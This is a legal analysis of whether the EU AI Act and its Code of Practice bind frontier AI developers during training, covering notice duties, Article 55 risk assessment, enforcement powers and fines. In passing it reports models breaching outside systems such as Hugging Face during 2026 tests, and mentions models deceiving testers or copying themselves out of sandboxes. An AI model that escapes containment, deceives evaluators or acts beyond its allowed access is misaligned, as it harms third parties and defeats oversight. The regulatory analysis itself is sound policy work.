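The Commission seems to have a working idea of which companies provide models with systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. The AI Office could have identified the companies that got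 the additional questions from notices, signatures to the Code of Practice or its own estimates.

Outsiders lack the information to tell whether a particular model should be on the list. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients when she confirmed the requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). In September the Commission also declined to comment on which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), which cites the German technology site heise.

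Even a complete list would reveal little about models still in training. Article 52(6) covers models that *have* systemic risk, and a model that a company reports before its training run does not yet have it. Once the run crosses the threshold, the Commission could still leave the model out to protect confidential business information. The company would surely ask it to, because competitors would learn from the entry that a new model was coming.

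## Safety duties that look back to the training run

The AI Office learns little from an Article 52 notice beyond the size of a training run. The duties that address a model's dangers are in Article 55. They are the strongest grounds for arguing that the Act regulates training itself, because a company can do much of what they require only while it is building the model.

### What Article 55 requires

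Article 55(1) sets out four extra duties for models with systemic risk: evaluation (point a), risk assessment and mitigation (point b), incident reporting (point c) and cybersecurity (point d). The text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya requires evaluations to follow standardised, state-of-the-art methods. According to the European Commission's FAQ, reports of serious incidents and possible corrective measures go to the AI Office without undue delay.

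Point (b) sets no starting date, so a company could ignore the risks of development throughout the training run. If it examined its training data a week before release and found that the data had taught the model to deceive its testers, it would still have assessed a risk that stems from development.

The idea of a duty that lasts through development comes from two recitals. Recital 114 expects providers to "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks" with measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". Recital 115 uses almost the same phrase for cybersecurity but qualifies it with "if appropriate". In paragraphs 22 to 24 of its guidelines, the European Commission starts that lifecycle at the large pre-training run and counts all the provider's later work on the model as part of it. It does so because developers distil, compress and merge models, which makes it hard to tell where one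 model ends and the next begins. For the continuous risk assessment, the Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and "before key decisions".

This starting point excludes the smaller experimental runs that, according to a footnote, may come before the large pre-training run. It also excludes decisions about the model's size and training data, which probably affect its abilities more than most of the company's later decisions.

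The guidelines are also inconsistent about the first days of training. Paragraph 27 applies the extra duties from the moment a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, which for the run on 100,000 chips is day 3.3. A model that crosses 10^25 FLOP only in post-training would complete its whole pre-training run before the extra duties applied. Paragraph 27 does not require a company whose advance estimate is above the threshold to begin assessing risks on the first day, though it would be reasonable to expect this.

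*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also treats the duties as continuous. It adds that providers typically cannot see harms that arise in a particular deployment. That is a reason for the duties to start early, since a company can study its model most closely while training and testing it.

### What signatories of the Code promise before release

The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, translates Article 55 into specific steps. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement by the experts who led the drafting, who assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter is more explicit about timing than the Act. Its first recital counts "development that occurs before and after" a model's release as part of the lifecycle.

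A signatory must adopt a Safety and Security Framework that describes how it manages systemic risk in the models it is developing, selling or using. For each main risk, the Framework normally sets measurable tiers of dangerous capability and the safeguards each tier requires. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning of models that do not yet exist.

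The signatory must approve the Framework "no later than four weeks after having notified the Commission" under Article 52, and "no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market". It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. For the 90-day run on 100,000 chips, a company that estimated its compute the day before training could notify the Commission on day 13, approve the Framework on day 41 and hand it over on day 48. By then the run would have used about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and be just over half finished.

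That timetable applies to a company writing its first Framework. A company with models already on sale should already have one, which it reviews once a year or when it has reason to think the Framework is inadequate. For such a company, a new training run might not lead to any new document for the AI Office.

During the run, signatories carry out "lighter-touch model evaluations" at trigger points, which they choose themselves and justify in the Framework. Trigger points can be based on time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. A company might, for example, run an automated test of hacking ability each time the compute doubles. These tests do not have to meet the standards for full evaluations, which usually involve independent outside evaluators. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for full evaluations in most cases. The full risk assessment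 is compulsory "at least before placing the model on the market", although worrying results from the lighter tests can bring it forward.

Measure 4.2 is the closest the Code comes to a rule for pausing training. Signatories will "only proceed with the development", release "and/or the use" of a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If a checkpoint on day 50 reaches a tier for which the company lacks the safeguards in its own Framework, the company should make the risk acceptable before continuing. The same applies if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

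The Code's limit on proceeding is weaker than it sounds, mainly because the company applies it. The company sets the tiers, runs the tests and decides what risk is acceptable, and the AI Office does not have to approve any of this. The Framework must describe whether outsiders, including governments, have a say in decisions to proceed, but the Code does not require that they have one. The Code also does not clearly require the company to decide formally during training whether the risk is acceptable if the lighter tests show no cause for concern. Measure 4.2 mentions withholding or restricting release, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. It does not mention pausing a training run, though a company could hardly fix a problem "prior to proceeding" without pausing. The company might also argue that the risk is acceptable while the model stays on its own well-guarded servers, whatever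 the model can do.

The security commitments require signatories to protect a model's parameters until they publish or securely delete them. The protection must at least account for insiders and for outside groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The listed measures include a registry of every device that stores the parameters, encryption, background checks on staff, and sandboxes (isolated environments) that make it harder for a model to copy itself out. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Early checkpoints usually are, so the exemption probably covers the first part of most training runs. The company needs the protections in place by the time its model overtakes the best downloadable one.

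Commitment 9 covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The deadline for the first report depends on the harm and runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the parameters or a model's copying itself out
- ten days for a death
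- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of Union rules that protect fundamental rights.

On its face, this includes a breach during a training run. That became important after the 2026 incidents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments.

Companies send the AI Office their most detailed document, the Model Report, "by the time they place a model on the market". A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay. The Model Report describes the training method and data, the test results and how the company decided to proceed with development. If a test on day 50 of a training run gives a worrying result, the AI Office may therefore first read about it several months later.

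A report on a model already on the market also describes in general terms how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ from its current ones. A signatory normally updates the reports on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The AI Office could therefore learn something about a training run in progress from the report on the model's predecessor.

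### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 organisations that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba (the Chinese developer of the Qwen models) were not on the list. The Commission warns that new signatures may take time to appear.

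A company that provides a model with systemic risk has the duties in Article 55 even if it does not sign the Code. It then has to show that it meets them by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses. Signing the Code does not seem to add any legal duty beyond the Act, because the Code is a way of demonstrating compliance with the Act. If Article 55 does not bind a company during training, a signatory that ignores Measure 4.2 halfway through a run is probably not breaking the law, although it is breaking a public promise.

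A signatory could argue, though weakly, that its commitments under the Code do not cover the training run. The Code's glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions, and Article 3(63) excludes models in development from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. But on that reading, the Code's references to development before release would mean almost nothing.

### The objection from Article 2(8)

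A duty to assess a model's risks months before it goes on sale is hard to describe as anything but a rule about development, and Article 2(8) excludes development from the Act until release. On this reading, Article 55 does not apply to that work. The Act's definition of a provider supports the same conclusion.

In the March 2025 version of its questions and answers, the European Commission said that Article 2(8) applies "as a general matter", but that some duties "explicitly or implicitly pertain to the development phase" of models intended for the market. Its examples were the duty to notify, the documentation of training and the duties in Article 55. The Commission seems to be relying on the familiar argument that a specific rule prevails over a general one.

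It does not work well here, because Article 2(8) limits the scope of the whole regulation. The legislators wrote one exception into the paragraph, for testing in real-world conditions, and could have added another for Article 55. Two of the Commission's three examples also make sense without an exception, because a company can document its training and assess the resulting risks in time for release. The third, the duty to notify, is harder because its deadline can pass before release.

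A better reply is that the exclusion ends once a model reaches the market, as recital 25 indicates for AI systems. The Commission treats the model then provided as the same one the company was training. The company's duty to assess risks from development therefore covers the training run, even though the run was exempt at the time.

How far this reply succeeds depends on what the company is accused of breaching. If the breach is releasing a model without properly assessing its risks, it happens on the day of release and Article 2(8) is no obstacle. Ordinary product law is similar, in that a manufacturer breaks the rules by selling a product without first analysing its hazards. But if the Commission wants to treat each evaluation the company skipped during the run as a separate breach, it has to explain how work done in February could have infringed the Act when the Act did not apply to it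 at the time. The Commission could answer that the company knew the rules and chose to release the model anyway, which addresses the unfairness but not the wording of Article 2(8).

Pistillo argues that development before any deployment arguably falls outside the Act. But in a footnote he distinguishes the question of internal use from the duties that providers may have for "covered" models before public release, citing Article 55 and Measures 1.2 and 4.2 of the Code. These positions are consistent if a covered model is one already in the Act's scope for another reason, such as use by the company's staff.

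Christoph Winter, general editor of the commentary for which Pistillo wrote his chapter, writes in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most important provisions are open to "more than one reasonable interpretation". Article 55 is a fair example. The interpretation that seems to fit the Act best is that Article 55 makes a provider responsible at release for what it learned, or failed to learn, about the model during training, and does not bind a company that has released nothing.

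### A model that never reaches the market

On that interpretation, Article 55 never applies to a model that its developer abandons or keeps to itself, unless internal use counts as placing it on the market. On the wide reading, the duties would presumably end when the company dropped its plan to sell the model in the Union.

This produces an odd result for the most dangerous models, which most need protection. Suppose a company finishes training, finds that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and shelves it, as Measure 4.2 envisages. The parameters are still on its servers, and a thief could do as much harm with them as with those of a released model. Under the Code, the company should protect them until it deletes them. But the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 binds only providers, and the company has avoided becoming one by not releasing the model. On either reading,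 the AI Office would probably have no cybersecurity duty to enforce for this model.

There is an exception if the shelved model is a version of one already on sale. The guidelines count the two as one model, and the Code expressly includes versions with few or no safeguards in a model's risk assessment. A company that sold a restricted version in Europe would therefore also have to keep the unrestricted one secure.

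### Punishing a failure after release

If the company releases the model in the Union, its chance of being penalised for a failure during training depends largely on whether that failure still affects the model.

Training data are the clearest case. The Code lists "filtering and cleaning training data" as a possible safety mitigation, and a company cannot easily apply it to a finished model. If the company skipped the filtering and the released model readily gives instructions for making weapons, the company is in breach from the day of release. The Commission can then use the history of the training run as evidence, even on the narrow reading.

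Under the wide reading, a company that ran none of the lighter tests during training but thoroughly evaluated its model before release breached the duty to assess risks continuously. Under the narrow reading, it did nothing wrong. Even an official who favoured the wide reading might see little reason to fine the company if its model turned out to be safe.

Security failures during training are harder to deal with afterwards. A company might leave its model's parameters badly protected for two months and tighten security a week before release. On the narrow reading, the company has not breached its duty if nobody stole the parameters, and if somebody did, a duty that starts at release comes too late to help.

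A developer might have to report an incident that happened during training. Suppose a model breaks into another company's network in May and goes on sale in September. Under the Code, the first report is due five days after the developer learns that its model was involved. Even on the narrow reading, the developer arguably has to report in September, because it is then a provider, it knows of a serious incident involving its model, and point (c) of Article 55(1) is not limited to incidents after release. This argument is untested, and the AI Office would still learn of the incident four months after it happened.

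The Commission should have evidence if the company signed the Code. Signatories keep a record of key decisions in their risk assessments and retain detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after release. A company that did not sign has the Article 53 documentation of how it trained and tested the model, but it may have no record of why it continued after a bad result.

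Enforcement began in August 2026, and the Commission promised to treat signatories that did not fully implement the Code in the year before that as acting in good faith. Much of the training for a model released in late 2026 may have taken place in that year, and the Commission would find it awkward to fine a signatory for lapses in that period that it had said it would tolerate.

### A duty during the run and a judgment after it

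The difference matters most for a company that sees a problem and continues training. In the earlier example, a checkpoint reached a risk tier on day 50 of a 90-day run, and the company lacked the safeguards for it. If a legal duty already applied and the AI Office knew about the problem, it could object on day 51, with 40 days of training left. If the company has to answer only at release, the AI Office reads about the decision in the Model Report. It can still act against the company or the model, but the model has already been trained.

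A later judgment can still influence the training run. A company that plans to sell in Europe knows it will have to explain its decisions, and it has a commercial reason to find problems early, because it would lose money on a model it cannot release. The influence is weaker on a company that could do without European customers, or that expects to gain more from being first than it could lose in a fine. It also does little to prevent harms that happen before release, such as theft of the parameters or a model's escape from a test environment.

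The law is firmer when a company continues to train a model it already sells in the Union, because the company is already a provider. Under the Code, further post-training that materially changes the model's abilities is a reason to update the Model Report, and the company must finish the full risk assessment before it offers the changed version. The AI Office could ask in June about reinforcement learning that will end in August, and Measure 4.2 would then reflect a duty the Office can enforce. A company that releases a model early and keeps improving it after release therefore does more of its training under enforceable duties than a rival that holds its model back until it is finished.

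## What the Commission can do while a run is in progress

Even if a company owes safety duties from the first week of training, the AI Office can enforce them then only if its powers apply during training. Those powers are in Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 of the Act. Suppose a company in California is on day 30 of a 90-day pre-training run and plans to sell the model in Europe later in the year. With 100,000 chips, as in the earlier example, it has used about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the threshold.

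Under Article 88, a national authority can ask the Commission to act on a model but cannot act itself. The Commission's powers apply to "the provider" of a general-purpose AI model, so it matters whether the company already sells one in the Union. An established company is a provider because of its older models, but a newcomer with nothing on the market is a provider only if the term is read broadly. If that reading is wrong, the newcomer can decline to answer the AI Office on day 30.

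The law firm Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) lists a clarification of the AI Office's enforcement powers among the main changes in the July 2026 amendment. The change seems to concern AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The Commission's consolidated texts of Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 show no amendments. The procedural rules the Commission adopted that month, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), matter more for a run in progress. They have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

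### Asking for information

Under *Article 91*, the Commission may request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. It does not have to suspect a breach. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants and set a deadline of its choosing.

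The Commission's power to request information under Article 91 is the one most likely to work on day 30 of a run, at least against an established company. The article refers to compliance by the provider, not only the compliance of one model, so the AI Office could ask whether the company is training anything that will exceed 10^25 FLOP and whether it has notified the Commission. The company could object that it has no obligations for an unreleased model, so the answer cannot be necessary for assessing its compliance. That objection is reasonable on the narrow reading, but a company that is wrong about it risks a fine, and most would probably rather answer.

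The AI Office can also learn something about the new model by asking about older ones. If a company has signed the Code, its safety framework covers models in development. If it keeps all its models on the same servers, it will find it hard to explain how it protects the released models' parameters without also explaining how it protects the new model's. All of this lets the AI Office learn about the run but gives it no authority over it.

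### Testing a half-trained model

*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office can do this either to assess compliance, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

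The procedural rules make this power stronger than the article suggests. The Commission may ask for the model's parameters, for access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and for permission to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction. It may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the testers did. But this part of the Act gives the Commission no power to inspect a provider's premises, as it has in competition cases, so it depends on the company to give it access.

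Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not mention release. On the wide reading, a checkpoint from day 30 of a run belongs to a model that already has systemic risk, so the AI Office can test it. On the narrow reading, the checkpoint is not yet a general-purpose AI model, so Article 92 does not apply. In July, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that advanced models must undergo evaluation before they reach the EU market (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The Act places that duty on the company, and it does not follow that the Commission may do the testing.

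The run may also end before the AI Office finishes testing. The law sets no deadlines for these steps, so the intervals here are guesses. The AI Office might request information on day 30, allow two weeks for the answer, and then take two weeks to consult the Board and order access. If the company took another week to provide access, testing would start on day 65. Testing for 20 business days, the Code's usual period for a full evaluation, would end on day 93, after the run. If the AI Office relied on systemic risk and skipped the information request, it could finish on day 79.

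The Commission would also need enough staff to examine runs before they finish. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36 in late July. Mätzler reports that the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. Virkkunen has announced a call to expand the Union's evaluation capacity and hopes the expanded capacity will be operational by 2027. For now, if a company has several large runs a year, the AI Office would probably examine few of them, if any, before they finished.

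### Alerts from the scientific panel

Under Article 90, the Commission's scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority of the panel and must contain the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and a justification. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider.

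An alert from the panel allows the Commission to use its powers in Articles 91 to 93 but gives it no new ones. On day 30, an alert could give the AI Office a reason to evaluate a model at once instead of asking for documents first. But the panel would have to know about the run, and experts outside the company seldom do.

The panel discusses dangers that arise before release. The European Commission's page *AI scientific panel* records a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, how far people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build better AI systems. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. It does not appear to have published any alerts.

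### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

The European Commission's text of *Article 93* contains its strongest powers over a model. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to do any of the following:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level
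- restrict the making available of the model on the market, or withdraw or recall it.

The third item is the most severe, but it affects only a model's availability on the market. Nobody can withdraw or recall a model that no customer has received. The Commission could perhaps restrict a future release, but the company could still train the model, use it internally and sell it in America and Asia.

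The second item might reach further, because the Act does not define or limit "mitigation measures". If an evaluation found that a model was acquiring a dangerous ability, pausing training would be an obvious way to reduce the risk. The Commission could point to a recital, reproduced by Springlex (2024), that introduces the list of measures with "inter alia" (among other things). A company would answer that the legislators named the severe measures and that stopping a training run was not among them. The company seems to have the better argument for a new model. For a model already on sale, the Commission could more defensibly ask the company to suspend further post-training until it had fixed a fault, since that training would change a product that Europeans were using.

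The first item leaves out Article 55, so the Commission cannot use it to demand a risk assessment from a company that has done none. It does cover Article 53, which requires a policy for complying with copyright law. The Commission expects providers to apply that policy throughout a model's lifecycle. On the wide reading, the Commission could ask the Californian company on day 30 to stop training on texts whose owners had validly refused permission. The company could remove those texts from the remaining 60 days of data, but removing what the model had already learned from them might mean restarting the training run.

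The Commission seems to have considered whether providers might have to retrain their models. Under its guidelines, providers of models released before August 2025 need not retrain a model, or make it unlearn material, where this is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. The Commission gave no such assurance for later models, so a developer that fears having to repeat a run costing hundreds of millions of euros has a strong reason to check its data from the start. Copyright may therefore be where these powers come closest to affecting training directly, although it has little to do with systemic risk.

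A request for measures also takes time. The Act gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, under which an authority normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. The authority can act faster in urgent cases.

Article 93 offers one way to obtain a binding limit on training, but it requires the company's consent. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, an established company could promise not to continue a run beyond a certain stage until it had installed better security. If it broke that promise, the Commission could reopen the case.

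### Blocking a release in advance

Article 5(3) of the procedural rules allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings. This requires both an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the company appears on first examination to have broken the Act. The measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission had proposed this in its draft, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

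If the wide reading is right, an order like this could affect the run on day 30, because failing to notify the Commission or to assess risks would already be an infringement. The Commission could then forbid the European launch while the model was still in training. On the narrow reading, no infringement is possible until release, so the Commission could issue an order on launch day at the earliest. Under either reading, the order would not forbid the company to continue the run.

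The legal basis for the order is open to challenge. Article 101(6) of the Act authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An implementing regulation may fill in details but may not create important new powers, and the part of the Act on model providers does not mention interim measures. In the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms, the legislators put the equivalent power in the law itself. The Commission can reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability and that the new rule only governs timing. This is plausible, but Article 93 refers to a request and the procedural rules refer to an order. Article 101 also does not list ignoring an interim order as a ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to treat the order as a measure under Article 93 to fine a company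 that ignored it.

### Fines

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the ceiling of 3 per cent or €15 million depends on turnover in the previous financial year. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act
- failing to answer a request for documents or information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
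- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failing to give access to a model for an evaluation.

Only the first could let the Commission punish a company for how it trained a model, and only if the Act imposed a duty on the company at the time or held it responsible at release. The others apply when a company fails to cooperate. If an established company sent the AI Office a false answer about its older models on day 30, it would be liable under any reading of the Act.

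The Commission is unlikely to fine the provider before the run ends. It must first send its preliminary findings, and the procedural rules give the provider at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages. If the Commission sent its findings on day 30, the provider would have until at least day 51 to respond. The provider can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

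The Commission can also fine a company years later. It has five years from the conduct, or from the day the conduct ends if it is continuous. Each formal step in an investigation, such as a request for documents, restarts the five-year period, up to a normal maximum of ten years in total. A company that neglects a duty on day 30 of a run may therefore be fined for it after several newer models have replaced the one it was training.

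The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Turnover includes sales of older models and unrelated products, and 3 per cent of it is about eleven days' sales. The €15 million figure applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. A newcomer that spends several hundred million euros on a single run may see it as a modest extra cost.

### The first requests, August 2026

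The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen told Euractiv that the copyright questions went to more than 30 developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal enquiries. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. She explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with others for months.

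The safety questions covered how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, including how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access companies give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Euronews has since linked some of the requests to that summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

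Secure environments matter both before and after release, so the AI Office is evidently willing to ask about the conditions in which companies develop and test models. But none of the reported questions were about the size, schedule or intermediate test results of a run in progress.

The AI Office titled its documents "Simple request for information", a term from competition law, where a company may decline to answer a simple request but must answer a formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring any request. But Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before a company that had not answered risked a fine. A company could use that extra step to delay its answer by some weeks, which is a long time in a 90-day run.

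Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative. He thinks the requests show that the AI Office now expects providers to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose and have systemic risk, written the documentation, appointed a representative, and signed the Code or found another way to comply.

Providers' cooperation had been uneven. In March an official complained that larger providers were reluctant to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). According to the Commission's help page, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, in one important way "nothing changes" when enforcement starts, because the technical dialogues continue and the formal powers are for cases in which talking is not enough.

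### Notices that do stop an activity

The duty to notify the Commission about a model doesn't delay training. Some other EU laws impose a *standstill*, which means that a notified activity can't start until the authority has cleared it or let a deadline pass. The best-known example is merger control. Under Article 7 of Regulation 139/2004, companies may not carry out a large enough merger before they have notified the Commission and received clearance. Work with dangerous genetically modified micro-organisms is a closer parallel to model training, because it is mostly research. Directive 2009/41/EC sorts such work into four risk classes, and laboratories need written consent for the top two.

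| | Merger control | Class 3 or 4 work with modified micro-organisms | Notice under Article 52 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the activity may start | After clearance, or if the Commission misses its deadline | After written consent | At any time |
| Time for the authority to decide | 25 working days, plus 90 for an in-depth review; both can be longer | 45 days for premises already approved for such work, otherwise 90 | No decision required |
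| Whom the rule covers | Companies with enough turnover in the Union, wherever they are based | Laboratories in the member states | Providers that place models on the Union market |

The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its turnover for going ahead with a merger before it is approved. In 2018 it fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million for taking control of PT Portugal too soon. The rule exists because two companies are very hard to separate once they have combined their staff, systems and secrets. A similar argument applies to training, because once a run is over the parameters exist, and a ban on sales in Europe does not make them less dangerous or harder to steal.

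The directive on micro-organisms shows that EU law can require permission for research. It covers research because the danger arises in the laboratory, whether or not anyone sells the result. National authorities can also suspend or end work they have already approved if new information shows a greater risk. The AI Act does not provide for this kind of order. But the directive covers only laboratories within the Union, and a standstill for AI training with the same limit would not cover the Californian company. A standstill based on turnover, like the merger rule, could cover the company if it already had sales in Europe, but would not cover a newcomer without them.

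The AI Act imposes a standstill on real-world testing of certain high-risk AI systems. Under Article 60, a company needs approval from the national authority before such a test, and in principle may assume it has approval if the authority does not answer within 30 days. Since the legislators included a standstill there, they probably left it out of Article 52 on purpose.

The effect of a 45-day standstill would depend on when a company estimated its training compute. A developer that notified the Commission when it reserved its chips, several months before training, would lose no time, while one that waited until the day before training would have 100,000 chips idle for six weeks. The rule would presumably lead companies to give notice early, which the Commission already wants but can only recommend.

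### How much pressure the European market exerts

Without the power to order a company to stop training, the Commission has to influence a run through the consequences the company expects afterwards. It can block or delay the European launch, fine the company based on its worldwide turnover and ask it difficult questions. In its guidelines, the Commission presents early contact during training as the way to avoid this, "to facilitate compliance and ensure timely market placement". Companies that don't follow the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

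The Act has no procedure for the AI Office to approve a model before launch, so a company that shares its test results early gets no guarantee that the Commission won't act against the model later. The closest thing to a guarantee is a Commission decision that makes the company's commitments binding.

A rough calculation suggests that the maximum fine is a greater threat than a block on a new model, unless the new model is much better than anything else the company sells. Suppose a company has a turnover of €40 billion, a quarter of it in the Union. The maximum fine is €1.2 billion. European sales are about €27 million a day, so a complete ban would cost the company as much as the fine after 44 days. But a block on a new model leaves the older ones on sale. If the new model would have raised European sales by a fifth, the company would lose about €5.5 million a day and take about seven months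 to lose €1.2 billion. These figures are sales, not profits, and customers who left for a rival might not return.

Some evidence of how companies respond when a European regulator can keep them out of the market exists, mostly from data protection law. Google left the Union out when it opened its Bard chatbot to more than 180 countries and territories in May 2023. It launched Bard there in July, after talks with the Irish data protection authority and changes to its notices and user controls. Italy's authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after adding information for users, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. In both cases the prospect of losing European users led the company to change its product, but there is no sign that it changed how either company trained its next large model.

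In August 2024, the Irish data protection authority went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to suspend the use of those data. Data protection law allows a regulator to ban the processing of personal data, a power the AI Office lacks, and the AI Act's exclusion for development leaves that law in place. However, the case concerned only those data and did not stop X's affiliate from developing the model.

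A company can also respond by withholding its model from the EU. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would do this with its upcoming multimodal models, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, did not grant rights in the multimodal versions to people or companies based in the EU. Meta lost little by this because it was giving the models away. A company that depends on subscriptions and business customers would lose more, though it could still sell elsewhere first and enter Europe some months later. It would lose little from the delay if it could answer the AI Office's questions in the meantime, and the delay would not change the training run.

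The Commission also has reasons not to use its strongest threat, which is to keep a model off the European market. In July Virkkunen said that "Europeans must have access to use" models with strong hacking abilities, since defenders need them to find weaknesses in their own software. The Commission had spent weeks that spring asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. A regulator cannot easily threaten to keep out a model it wants for its own agencies and industry, and companies presumably know this. The threat is more credible against a model with a close substitute already on sale in Europe.

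This pressure probably works best on precautions that cost little relative to the run: keeping records, filtering data, securing the parameters, testing checkpoints and talking to the AI Office early. A company that intends to sell in Europe would be foolish to omit them. The pressure is much less likely to make a company halt a run on day 30, when idle chips cost money every hour and the European penalty is uncertain and months away. There seems to be no public case of a company pausing or shortening a large pre-training run because of the AI Act. Companies rarely explain such decisions, so it may have happened, but the Commission has not reported a case either, though it would have every reason to publicise one.

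## The 2026 test-environment incidents and the debate on changing the law

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had breached the systems of outside organisations during internal testing. One of these organisations was Hugging Face, a platform with EU customers where developers share AI models and data. The European Commission now has to decide whether the AI Act applies to an accident in a developer's own test environment. Its decision also matters for training runs, because the same sentence of Article 2(8) excludes both testing and training before release.

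### Which models were on the market

The Article 2(8) exclusion ends for a model once its developer places it on the market, so the legal position depends first on which models took part in the tests. Accounts of the OpenAI incident differ. MLex (2026) and Küsters's comment for the German think tank cep, *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, describe unreleased models. The Next Web reports that two models took part, one of them OpenAI's flagship, Sol. Zhang's Huxiu article describes a model that OpenAI built for internal research and never meant to release. These accounts are consistent if Sol was on the market and the other model was not.

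If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, it could not rely on Article 2(8) for tests of Sol, however experimental they were. As Sol's provider, it would have had all the duties in Article 55, including reporting serious incidents. Zhang notes that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the tests, but this would make no difference, since the Commission treats versions from one large pre-training run as the same model. The description of Sol as a "flagship" suggests that it was on sale, but does not establish that OpenAI had launched it in the Union by the time of the test.

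The other model's legal status depends on how OpenAI made it. If OpenAI made it by further post-training of a model already on the market, the Commission would count the two as one. If it came from a new pre-training run, it was a separate model not yet placed on the market, and OpenAI could use all the arguments that protect a company still training a new model. Zhang observes that developers nearly always upgrade existing frontier models rather than train new ones from scratch. If OpenAI did so here, the Commission has a stronger case than one might expect for an "unreleased" model. The Commission can ask OpenAI how it made the model, because OpenAI is certainly the provider of other models.

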